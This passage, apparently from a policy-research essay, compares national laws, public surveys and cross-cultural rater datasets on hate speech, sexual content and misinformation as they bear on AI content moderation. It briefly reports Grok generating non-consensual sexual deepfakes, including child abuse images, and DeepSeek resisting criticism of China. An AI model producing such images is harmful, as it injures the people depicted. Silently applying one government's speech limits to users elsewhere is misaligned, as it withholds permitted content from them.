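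European and Canadian regulators focused more on consent, privacy and the platform's duties. The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority warned of privacy violations and possible crimes, and that Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation. Police working for the Paris prosecutor raided X's office in an inquiry partly into images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission began to investigate whether X had assessed and reduced Grok's risks, as EU law requires. In March, DutchNews.nl's *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026) reported that a Dutch court had ordered the app disabled in the Netherlands.

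Authorities also applied different thresholds to images of children. Vergnolle writes that Grok users produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Australia's online safety regulator said in January that the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the country's legal definition of such material. The regulator hadn't reviewed all the images, so both statements can be true. Even so, a developer can learn little from a word like "sexualized" about whether a particular picture is illegal.

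In Britain, the question was which parts of the service the law covered. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) examines X's duties under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, with the investigation still open, Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography. The Act applies to what people encounter on X, but according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, it gave Ofcom no power to investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images, so whether a picture fell within Ofcom's remit could depend on where the user made it.

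xAI chose localization. On 14 January it announced that it had restricted image editing and, as The Herald reports, blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal". It didn't name them. A user could not tell from the announcement which countries' laws xAI had consulted, or how it had interpreted them. Malaysia restored access that month after X added safety measures, and the Philippines said it would do the same after xAI promised to remove the image-manipulation tools.

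### The European ban on nudification

The episode also led to a new law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added two prohibitions to the AI Act. They began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One concerns AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material.

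A company that puts an AI system on the market breaks the ban if it built the system to produce the prohibited material, as the makers of "nudify" apps do. It also breaks the ban if it offers a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards against it. An organization that merely uses the system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make such material.

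Under the second route, safety classifiers become part of legal compliance for general image generators. The possible safeguards mentioned in the regulation's introductory paragraphs include refusal training, prompt filters and "content classification". A company's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing it, so companies don't have to block every image. The legal standard will therefore depend partly on how well other companies' classifiers work.

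The ban covers a believable nude of a real politician standing on the moon, because the body has to look real but the scene does not. It does not cover cartoons or realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are covered. An image of someone in an ordinary bikini would therefore fall outside the ban, though xAI's restriction on "revealing clothing" might stop it. The ban also leaves room for medical images, virtual fitting rooms and authorized safety testing.

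This is a different concept of harm from the sexual content categories in most taxonomies. AILuminate tests whether a chatbot has produced pornography. The European rule is based on whether an identifiable person agreed to the image, and it doesn't restrict adult pornography that depicts no identifiable person. A classifier can estimate how explicit a picture is, but it can't determine consent from the image. Under the regulation, companies that offer tools for making intimate images are expected to collect proof of consent by other means.

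Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Soares's *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. Early compliance was poor. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

Vergnolle thinks Europe probably needed to enforce its existing prohibitions more than it needed a new one. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, but X did not assess Grok in any of the three annual reports it had published. In one of them, it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

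### False information

Suppose a post falsely claims that a city's tap water is poisonous and that officials are covering it up. The author names nobody and isn't selling anything.

In the United States the post is probably protected. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, lied about having received the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a law against false claims to military decorations. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down that law six to three. Four of the six justices in the majority rejected any general exception to free speech protection for false statements, partly because they feared giving the government power to decide what is true. They thought other people could usually correct a lie by speaking up. The other two would have allowed a narrower law, and Congress passed one in 2013 that covers only lies about medals told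 to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

American law still punishes fraud, perjury and defamation, in which the lie does a particular kind of harm. AILuminate's defamation category follows a similar logic. Political speech gets especially strong protection. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive deepfakes of election candidates, although the Supreme Court has suggested that states may ban messages meant to mislead people about how and when to vote.

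A minister in Singapore could act against the water post directly. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA) lets any minister issue an order if a false statement of fact has reached people in Singapore and the minister considers action in the public interest. The usual order requires the author or platform to display a correction but leaves the original post online. A stronger order requires removal. To challenge an order, the recipient must first ask the minister to reconsider and can then appeal to the High Court.

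POFMA excludes opinions, but a statement counts as false if it is misleading even in part, so the law's reach depends heavily on what officials treat as a factual claim. Someone who knowingly spreads a falsehood can go to prison if it is likely to harm public health, influence an election or reduce confidence in the government, among other effects. Singapore later banned realistic deepfakes of candidates during elections, a rule similar to the California restriction that the American judge had found unconstitutional.

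The EU has no general ban on false statements, although some member states punish particular kinds. The Digital Services Act instead requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. A platform could respond to the water post by labelling it or recommending it to fewer people. It might also lawfully leave the post alone if its system handled such rumours adequately overall.

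That duty is hard to turn into a classifier label because the law concerns the effect of millions of posts and the design of the service, while a classifier judges one item. Enforcement hasn't yet clarified much. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers, not for any false post. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't secure consequences over images that are almost certainly illegal, it will struggle even more with disinformation.

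In China, the author of the water post could face up to three years in prison, or up to seven if the consequences were serious. The criminal law covers people who invent or knowingly spread false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police emergencies online and seriously disturb social order. Police can punish lesser cases with short detentions. The 2023 rules for AI providers prohibit generating "false and harmful" information, as well as content that undermines state power or national unity. Since September 2025, providers and platforms have also had to label AI-generated content.

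The Chinese rules place falsehood alongside disloyalty, so a "misinformation" label from a Chinese dataset may reflect concerns about authority as well as accuracy. Singapore's list of harms also includes loss of confidence in the government. An American court would usually treat a citizen's accusation against the government as the speech most in need of protection, even if some of its facts were wrong.

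### Where laws agree and where they conflict

The table simplifies the main rules for adults who publish content and leaves out many exceptions. Germany's row includes EU rules that apply there.

| Jurisdiction | Hate | Sexual content | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Protected, apart from incitement to imminent lawless action, threats and a few other exceptions | Adult pornography is lawful unless obscene; publishing realistic intimate deepfakes without consent is a crime | Mostly protected, apart from fraud, defamation and similar harms |
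| Germany | Incitement to hatred, Holocaust denial and Nazi symbols are crimes | Adult pornography is lawful with age limits; the EU bans nudification tools | No general ban; very large platforms must manage systemic risks |
| India | Promoting enmity and maliciously insulting a religion are crimes | Publishing sexually explicit material online is a crime | No general ban; false reports that stir up enmity or public alarm can be crimes |
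| Singapore | Inciting racial or religious hostility and insulting a religion can be crimes | Distributing obscene material is a crime, as is sharing altered intimate images without consent | Ministers can order corrections or removal |
| China | Serious incitement of ethnic hatred is a crime | Distributing obscene material is a crime | Some false reports are crimes; AI providers have broader duties |

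The five countries agree most about harm to identifiable people. All of them prohibit sexual images made by abusing real children, and all have ways to punish threats and fraud. Agreement on non-consensual sexual deepfakes is growing quickly, though the details still differ. The countries agree less when the alleged victim is a religion, public morality or the state. This pattern can help a developer judge which categories could have similar rules everywhere, but the disputes over drawings and underwear show that those categories still need definitions.

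Most of the remaining differences don't force a company to break one country's law to obey another's. No American law requires a chatbot to deny the Holocaust. The First Amendment restrains the government, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of other people's posts as expression that the Constitution can protect. A company can therefore comply with both German and American law by refusing to produce Holocaust denial anywhere.

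That makes the strictest rule attractive to a cautious legal department. But applying the strictest rule in every category would subject users in Berlin to Indonesia's rules on pornography and users in Chicago to China's rules on criticizing the state. Some models may already apply their home country's restrictions to users elsewhere. In a test reported by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek resisted writing posts that accused China of destabilizing the Middle East.

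Direct conflicts between countries' laws are rarer and usually arise when a government requires a platform to publish something. A correction notice under Singapore's POFMA requires a platform to display the minister's account of the facts, and an American court would probably not uphold an equivalent order from a US official. The platform can avoid most of the conflict by showing the notice only to users in Singapore, as long as it can tell where its users are.

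### Why a statute is weak evidence of what people believe

These laws can differ from what most people in a country believe, which is a good reason not to label training data as if they summarised national values. Ireland's constitution required blasphemy to be an offence, and in 2009 parliament passed a law with fines of up to €25,000. In a referendum nine years later, about 65% of voters chose to remove the requirement. Shortly before that vote, the statute did not reflect the views of most of the people who voted.

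American free speech law can mislead in the opposite direction, because constitutional rights are meant to protect some speech that elected legislatures would ban. When the Supreme Court protected flag burning in 1989, 48 of the 50 states had laws against desecrating the flag. Likewise, *Brandenburg* and *Alvarez* don't show that Americans find hateful speech or lies harmless.

India's offence of insulting a religion dates from 1927, when Britain ruled the country. The Indian parliament kept it in the new code, which is some evidence of support, but legislators often carry over old offences without reconsidering each one. In China, voters cannot replace the national leaders who approve the laws.

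Even when a law against incitement has firm democratic backing, people can disagree about how to enforce it, including whether a particular post justifies a police raid. A motion in the Bundestag called for a systematic review of when German authorities search homes and seize devices in incitement investigations under section 130, citing concerns about fundamental rights.

Criminal law also can't show what a rater would accept from a chatbot, because it only covers what people can be punished for saying. An American who finds Holocaust denial abhorrent may want a chatbot to refuse to write it, yet oppose jailing a neighbour who posts it. A German may support the criminal ban but want the chatbot to reproduce a denier's arguments for a history class.

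## What people in different countries say should be restricted

Statutes are an indirect guide to what people want to restrict, so several research teams have asked people directly. Most of their surveys are about social media posts, though a few questions are about AI. In two projects, members of the public helped shape a chatbot's rules.

### Sixty-six harms in eight countries

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, about 200 in each. Each person considered 33 kinds of content, drawn at random from a list of 66 that included hate speech, such as a post saying that people from a certain country are insects. For each kind, respondents stated how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other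 content.

The researchers asked for sums of money because a five-point scale can't show how much worse the most severe harms are. When Americans rated how upsetting each item was on such a scale, child exploitation imagery scored less than twice as high as clickbait, but it scored almost 15 times as high when measured in money. The team capped extreme answers, put each person's amounts on a common scale and averaged the two sums into a severity score, then used the scores to rank the 66 harms for each country.

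The table shows the median rank of three of the study's nine topic groups, where 1 is the most severe harm and 66 the least.

| Country | Vulnerable groups, such as children | Sexual content | Spam and platform abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9 | 39.5 | 59.5 |
| Egypt | 18.5 | 21.5 | 61.5 |
| India | 13 | 30.5 | 57.5 |
| Indonesia | 16 | 37.5 | 56.5 |
| Philippines | 9 | 32 | 57.5 |
| Turkey | 9 | 37.5 | 61.5 |
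| United States | 5.5 | 32 | 59.5 |
| Vietnam | 18 | 43.5 | 56.5 |

Respondents in every country surveyed ranked spam near the bottom of the nine topics. Respondents in six countries ranked harms to vulnerable groups highest, while Egyptians put mass-scale harms such as terrorism first and Vietnamese respondents put financial harm first.

The figure for sexual content varied much more across countries, from 21.5 in Egypt to 43.5 in Vietnam. Indonesia bans pornography and the United States mostly allows it, yet Indonesians ranked sexual content slightly lower than Americans did. A ranking only shows what people consider worse than something else, so this doesn't mean Indonesians approve of sexual content.

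Rankings of some individual items varied even more. The sexualization of minors and depictions of self-injury each differed by 45 places between the countries that ranked them highest and lowest. The gap was 43 places for adult sexual activity, sexually explicit language and marijuana sales. Respondents across countries agreed that child exploitation was severe, which is consistent with the high ranking of harms to children. They disagreed about the sexualization of minors, a vaguer related category, much as laws differ over drawings.

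Eighteen of the 66 harms moved by at least 33 places, half the length of the list. None of the 18 was false news or a type of hate speech. Countries differed less on those harms, though Vietnamese and Indonesian respondents ranked false news and dehumanizing speech as relatively severe, while Brazilians and Americans gave more weight to hate speech that calls for excluding people. The survey included no western European country, so it couldn't capture the transatlantic disagreement about hate speech that is clearly visible in the law.

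These gaps probably overstate the disagreement. Each compares the two most extreme of eight countries, and each country's average for an item comes from only about 100 ratings. In every country, the severity scores followed an exponential curve, *y = Ae^(kx)*, where *x* is an item's position counted from the bottom. The growth rate *k* ranged from 0.015 in India to 0.031 in Vietnam, so moving up one place raised severity by only about 1.5% to 3%, and chance could easily shift an item several places. A gap of 45 places is harder to attribute to chance because it corresponds to a two- to fourfold difference in severity.

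Jiang and colleagues conclude that a single global set of rules falsely implies that people everywhere see harm in the same way, and they recommend customizing moderation by country. Their figures also show considerable agreement. The correlation between two countries' rankings, which would be 1 if the order were identical, ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. The team sorted the countries into five clusters, placing Brazil with the United States, for example, but the clusters were not sharply separated. Researchers have since regrouped the data by cultural zone, a group of countries with similar average answers in the World Values Survey.

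The list of harms came from social media platforms' rules, and Facebook funded the study. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that American companies defined the categories and that people elsewhere may experience abuse that the list doesn't describe. Because Egyptians were ranking Facebook's categories, the survey can't show which categories they would have written themselves.

### Free speech in principle and in particular cases

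People support free speech more readily in principle than when they have to accept particular statements. Pew Research Center's *Importance of press freedom, free speech and freedom on the internet* (2025) reports widespread support for all three freedoms across 35 countries. The Future of Free Speech's *Who cares about free speech* (2021) found that more than 90% of respondents supported free speech in principle, but fewer did when they had to weigh it against other concerns.

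The Future of Free Speech (2025) repeated the exercise in 33 countries. The polling company YouGov and its partners surveyed more than 52,000 people in October 2024, according to an article by Latham. Three of the eight questions behind the resulting index are about censorship in general, including whether it is important that "people can say what they want without government censorship". The other five are about whether people should be allowed to make statements that criticize the government, offend a religion, offend minorities, support homosexual relationships or insult the national flag.

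Average support ranged from 54% to 88%. It was highest in Norway and Denmark and lowest in Jordan. Hungary and Venezuela were also in the top five, although their citizens have relatively little freedom of expression in practice.

People in two countries with the same score may still want to restrict different kinds of speech, and so may two groups within a country. Women were less willing than men to allow offensive statements about minorities, their own religion or the flag, but more willing to allow statements approving of homosexual relationships. In most countries, support for allowing such statements was lower and more divided than support for free speech in general. Some respondents therefore want to restrict speech that American companies' hate categories are partly meant to protect.

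Opinions can also change faster than a company revises a taxonomy. NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* reports that the share of young Americans who would allow people to insult the flag fell from 71% in 2021 to 43% in a newer survey.

The Future of Free Speech asked mainly what governments should prevent, not what platforms should remove. In late 2024, researchers at Oxford and the Technical University of Munich asked about platforms in a survey of around 13,500 people in Australia, Brazil, South Africa, the United States and six European countries. University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* (2025) reports that 79% wanted platforms to remove incitements to violence. The figure was 86% in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia, and 63% in the United States. Only 17% thought users should be free to post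 offensive content to criticize particular groups. Support for this was highest in the United States (29%) and lowest in Brazil (9%).

Respondents disagreed about who should have the main responsibility for a safe environment. Across the ten countries, 35% chose platforms, 31% individual citizens and 30% governments. In Germany and France, 37% chose the government, compared with 14% in Slovakia. People may therefore accept a rule from one institution but object to it from another.

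### One hateful post in ten countries

In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (2026), the same researchers, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, asked 13,475 people to imagine a post attacking someone for their ethnicity or skin colour, their gender or their sexual orientation. The post called for punishment and added, "We are not doing enough to rid us of those filthy animals." Respondents could choose to leave it up, add a warning, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account.

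Overall, 72% chose removal or suspension, 21% preferred a warning or reduced visibility, and about 7% would have done nothing. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. The target of the post usually made little difference, but Americans were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose removal or suspension when it attacked sexual orientation than when it attacked gender.

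Even the American majority for removal was modest, though the researchers had deliberately chosen an extreme post, modelled on an example of a violation in X's own rules. The comment about the Catholic Church is much milder and would presumably divide people more. Support for removing the extreme post was somewhat lower than the 79% who wanted to remove incitement in general. The comparison is rough because the two questions offered different options, but it fits the researchers' warning that people may endorse broad principles they wouldn't apply in practice.

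Before showing the post, Theocharis and colleagues asked "how important is freedom of speech relative to the harm it might cause", with answers from 0 for free speech to 100 for protection from harm. In all ten countries, people closer to the protection end were more likely to want removal or suspension. The gap in support between people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of this scale within each country was 11 percentage points in Slovakia and 30 in Sweden and the United States. The 30-point gap is larger than the 26-point gap between the American and French averages. Political ideology also mattered, except in Slovakia and South Africa, and people on the right were generally less supportive of removal.

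A company that wrote a separate hate policy for each country would therefore still face much of the disagreement. If it followed the American majority and removed this post, it would go against what 44% of American respondents wanted.

### Who answers, and in whose words

Translation can change what a question means. Theocharis and colleagues asked about skin colour or ethnic group instead of "race" because people in some countries, including Germany, consider the concept of race inappropriate. Professional translators produced the national versions and local academics checked them. Jiang and colleagues also used professional translators, but their scenarios started from English terms such as "creep shots", which may have no close equivalent. Differences between countries could therefore reflect different readings of the question as well as different values.

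Both teams recruited respondents online, which excludes people without internet access and those who don't join survey panels. The Oxford and Munich survey covered only ages 16 to 69, according to a press release on Presseportal. The Indian sample in the study by Jiang and colleagues consisted of 213 Facebook users who answered in Hindi, which is not the first language of most Indians. Pew Research Center interviewed 40,494 adults outside the United States by telephone or in person for *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (2025), so it could include people who are offline.

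In authoritarian countries, where criticizing the government can be risky, people might hesitate to tell an interviewer that it should be allowed. They might also distrust an anonymous web form. Low support for free speech in these countries could therefore partly reflect caution. Venezuela's high score suggests that fear doesn't always have this effect, but it is hard to tell guarded answers from sincere ones in a survey.

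### What people would let an AI produce

The Future of Free Speech's 33-country survey also included questions about generative AI. Jacob Mchangama, the think tank's director, describes the answers in *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an article for the American free speech group FIRE. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support was lowest for deepfakes of politicians, at no more than 38% in any country. In the United States it was 21.5%, according to Reason. Respondents answered more than a year before the Grok deepfake scandal.

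In every country except Taiwan, the most popular option was for both governments and technology companies to regulate AI. People were more willing to leave social media unregulated, or to let only companies regulate it. Developers therefore can't assume that someone who tolerates an offensive post would accept the same words from a chatbot.

Countries do not necessarily rank the same way on AI-generated speech as on free speech in general. Pakistan is near the bottom of the general free speech index, but NextShark reports that Pakistanis and Indians were among the most permissive about AI-generated speech, unlike people in Japan and France. A company that based its chatbot's rules on the general index could make them too strict in one country and too loose in another.

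Mchangama, who campaigns for free expression, doesn't think companies or governments should impose restrictions just because people ask for them. He worries that blocking lawful but controversial content would give both too much control over what people can learn.

### A constitution written by a thousand Americans

Survey answers change a chatbot only if someone turns them into rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, with a team from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic had already trained its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of written principles that the model uses to choose between possible answers. The team wanted to see what would happen if the public supplied the principles.

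The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region but not by race, and screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with requests a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

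Software divided the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the percentages of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 95% and 80% agreement scored 0.76, while one with 100% and 60% agreement scored 0.60, despite having a majority in both groups. The researchers selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at about 0.72.

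The method was meant to prevent a large group from overruling a small one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to "a kind of rule by the majority", and the arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose Catholics made up a tenth of each opinion group, and all of them rejected a statement about religious insults that everyone else supported. The statement would score 0.81 and enter the constitution. The formula protects the groups that the software finds in the votes, which may not be the groups that a rule affects.

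About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues found little polarization overall and saw this as a sign that public participation could cross partisan divides. But the cutoff dropped the statements on which the groups disagreed most, so the public constitution is a poor guide to how Americans would settle contested cases.

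To test the effect, the team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked "Was the moon landing faked?", the public model explained at length the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public model also declined more often to give political opinions. Huang and colleagues attribute both tendencies to the public's emphasis on objectivity.

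They didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. They also left the models to resolve conflicts between principles, and acknowledged that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. For instance, a rule to be impartial doesn't settle whether a chatbot should help write the comment about the Church.

### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

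For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge specific answers and so help revise its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. About a third of them lived in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their own language, but they all had to be able to read English.

Without reading the Model Spec itself, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer was debatable. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people and the model ordered a pair of answers the same way about 80% of the time, but two random rankings would do so half the time.

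Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These overlap with the categories on which laws and taxonomies differ, although OpenAI's participants were judging a chatbot's answers rather than other people's posts.

OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared, turned them into proposed changes and reviewed those internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI revised its guidance on political content but declined to allow political content tailored to individuals, because of the risk of targeted persuasion. It also postponed a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, saying the proposal needed more research and product work.

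OpenAI did not treat the rankings as binding votes, partly because participants judged each answer in isolation. Someone could favour erotica without considering how to keep it from children. The company also weighed risks that its data couldn't show, such as mass political manipulation. But it had also limited the public's influence in advance, by making changes less likely the higher a rule stood in the Model Spec's hierarchy.

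A single consultation may also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the teams the company funded to experiment with public input saw opinions change often, sometimes from day to day. In the Model Spec project, OpenAI didn't ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

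## What happens when raters from different countries label the same content

Most surveys ask about kinds of content, but classifiers learn from labels on particular texts and images. People who agree that platforms should remove hate speech may still disagree about whether a given joke is hate speech. Several research teams have tested for such disagreement by showing the same items to raters in different countries.

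### Why the items have to be the same

If raters in one country call 30% of a set of posts hateful and raters in another call 15% of a different set hateful, the first group may be stricter, but it may also have seen worse posts or worked from a broader definition. A crossed design, in which every group labels the same items under the same instructions, rules out the last two explanations.

Labels may also differ between countries for reasons other than norms. Some raters may be reading a second language or a translation, and researchers often have to recruit through a different company in each country. Chance also affects the result when a handful of people decide a country's label.

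### Posts and memes in five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built CREHate, a set of 1,580 posts in English. They took 980 from an existing dataset of mostly American content and collected 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa by searching for hateful words that residents had suggested. Five people in each of these four countries and the United States labelled every post as hate or not hate, and each country's label was its majority vote.

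One post is a joke about someone planting trees in Harlem "for free public transit". It compares Black people to monkeys, but a reader has to know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York to see the insult. Majorities in four countries called it hate, but most South African raters did not. They may have been unfamiliar with Harlem rather than more tolerant of racism.

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) made a similar comparison with 300 memes in *Multi3Hate*. They translated the English captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, had native speakers correct the translations, and recruited at least five raters per meme in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Only the German raters judged the meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. Most people outside Germany would have no reason to connect it with New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne,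 which led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a dispute about Germany's refugee policy.

| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| All five countries give the same label | 56.2% | 44% |
| Two countries agree, on average | 78.8% | 74% |
| Pair that agrees most | Australia and Britain, 83.7% | United States and Germany, 78% |
| Pair that agrees least | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | United States and India, 67% |
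| Two random groups agree, on average | 81% | 79% |

The last row gives a baseline for the disagreement in the first. Both teams repeatedly drew two groups of five raters at random, ignoring nationality, and checked how often their majority labels matched. In CREHate, random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts and pairs of countries on about 21%. Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore have appeared between almost any two groups of five. Nationality added about two percentage points on average in CREHate, but seven between Singapore and South Africa. In Multi3Hate, it added about five on average and 12 between the United States and India.

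This comparison probably understates the effect of nationality, because the random groups mixed people from all five countries. Two panels from the same country might have agreed more often than the random groups did. Australians and Britons agreed with each other more than the random groups did.

Some of the national differences may also have come from recruitment. In CREHate, Singapore's labels differed most from those of the other countries, and Singapore was the only country where Lee and colleagues recruited raters through the company Tictag. The crossed design can't separate differences due to nationality from differences due to recruitment through Tictag.

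Agreement also varied with the content's origin and topic. Pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the CREHate posts from the older, mostly American dataset and 76.2% of those collected from the other four countries. In Multi3Hate, agreement averaged 78% on memes about religion and 61% on memes about transgender people. American and Chinese raters agreed on only 42% of the transgender memes, less than the 50% expected if they had chosen labels by coin toss. That figure is probably based on about 20 memes, since the topic was one of 15.

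Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the US and India why Americans and Indians had labeled certain memes differently. About 85% of their explanations concerned culture, such as social norms, sensitivity about minorities, historical context or a stereotype that exists in only one of the countries. Language errors made up 5%. But these people were recruited for their knowledge of both cultures and asked why the two disagree, so they were likely to give cultural reasons.

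### Comments and chatbot answers

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered far more of the world. The team asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The dataset, also known as D3, contains 4,554 comments, including the one about the Catholic Church. Each person rated 40 items, and each comment got ratings from at least three people in each of eight regions. All the comments were in English, and the team accepted only people who said they read and wrote it well, so the raters from China or Egypt were not typical of their countries.

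Agreement was low everywhere. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, raters from the same region scored between 0.09 and 0.14, and raters from different regions scored between 0.09 and 0.11. An index described in *GRASP* (2023) divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with one another. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America. It was 1.00 for the Sinosphere, the study's name for China and culturally related countries, where raters agreed with outsiders as much as with each other.

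Davani and colleagues also grouped raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. One of the six groups was more cohesive than any region, with an index of 1.46, while another scored only 0.75. Raters with similar moral values can therefore be more cohesive than raters from the same region, but they aren't always.

The choice of comments explains part of the low agreement. Half were comments that earlier raters had probably disagreed about, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, which divided the regions most. One comment asks whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage can "change God's law an iota". Majorities in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions found it offensive, while majorities in Oceania, the Sinosphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. The regions did not divide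 simply into religious and secular societies. With as few as three raters per region, one person could also have changed a region's label.

DICES-990 covers only two countries but has many more raters per item. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes how 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings on 24 safety criteria. In an example reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), a user says twice that they are fine, and the chatbot answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to say whether they perceived the answer as unsafe "for any reason", including violence, bias and misinformation. They could find the reply considerate or cold, and those who found it cold had to decide for themselves whether that made it unsafe.

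Indian raters were stricter than American raters. According to an analysis by Saakyan and colleagues, a majority of Indians would probably call about 23% of the answers unsafe, while a majority of Americans would probably say the same of about 13%.

Davani and colleagues warn that if one group finds more content offensive, it doesn't follow that platforms should moderate content differently for that group. They also don't treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's.

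### How much a rater's culture predicts

Countries also differ in the age, gender and ethnicity of the people who sign up as raters, so demographics could explain what looks like a national difference. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo looked for datasets that could separate the two. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight reported both the demographics and the geography of the raters. Four were CREHate, D3, DICES-990 and the survey by Jiang and colleagues. The other four were NLPositionality, on hate speech; PRISM, on chatbot conversations; CulturalFrames, on stereotypes in AI-generated images; and DIVE, on the safety of such images.

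The team grouped raters by cultural zone rather than by country. The zones are based on the World Values Survey, in which two scales explain more than 70% of the differences between countries. One scale runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The zones also reflect history and religion, and they don't always match geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

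Saakyan and colleagues then used a multilevel model, a regression that allows for the fact that the same person rates many items and many people rate the same item. The basic version is

*H_ij = β_0 + u_i + v_j + ε_ij*

and the version with culture and demographics is

*H_ij = β_0 + β_C·C_i + β_E·E_i + β_A·A_i + β_G·G_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij*

The terms have these meanings:

- *H_ij* is the rating that rater *i* gives item *j*.
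- *β_0* is the starting point, the expected rating from someone in the reference groups, for example a young man in the English-speaking zone.
- *C_i* records the rater's cultural zone, and *β_C* is how far each zone's ratings lie, on average, above or below the reference zone's.
- *E_i*, *A_i* and *G_i* do the same for ethnicity, age and gender.
- *u_i* is how strict or lenient this rater is compared with others of the same background.
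- *v_j* is how harmful raters in general find this item.
- *ε_ij* is whatever is left over.

For datasets with yes-or-no labels, the same terms predict the odds that a rater says "unsafe". The team fitted the model with and without *β_C* to test whether the cultural zone improved the fit beyond demographics. It did in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were DIVE and NLPositionality, where 97% of raters came from a single zone.

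The improvement was real but small. Adding the zone reduced the unexplained variance between raters, the spread of *u_i*, by an average of 4.64%. Much of that average comes from CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18.5%. CulturalFrames doesn't have a crossed design. Raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so its zone effect could partly reflect the images. Without it, the average reduction is about 2.7%.

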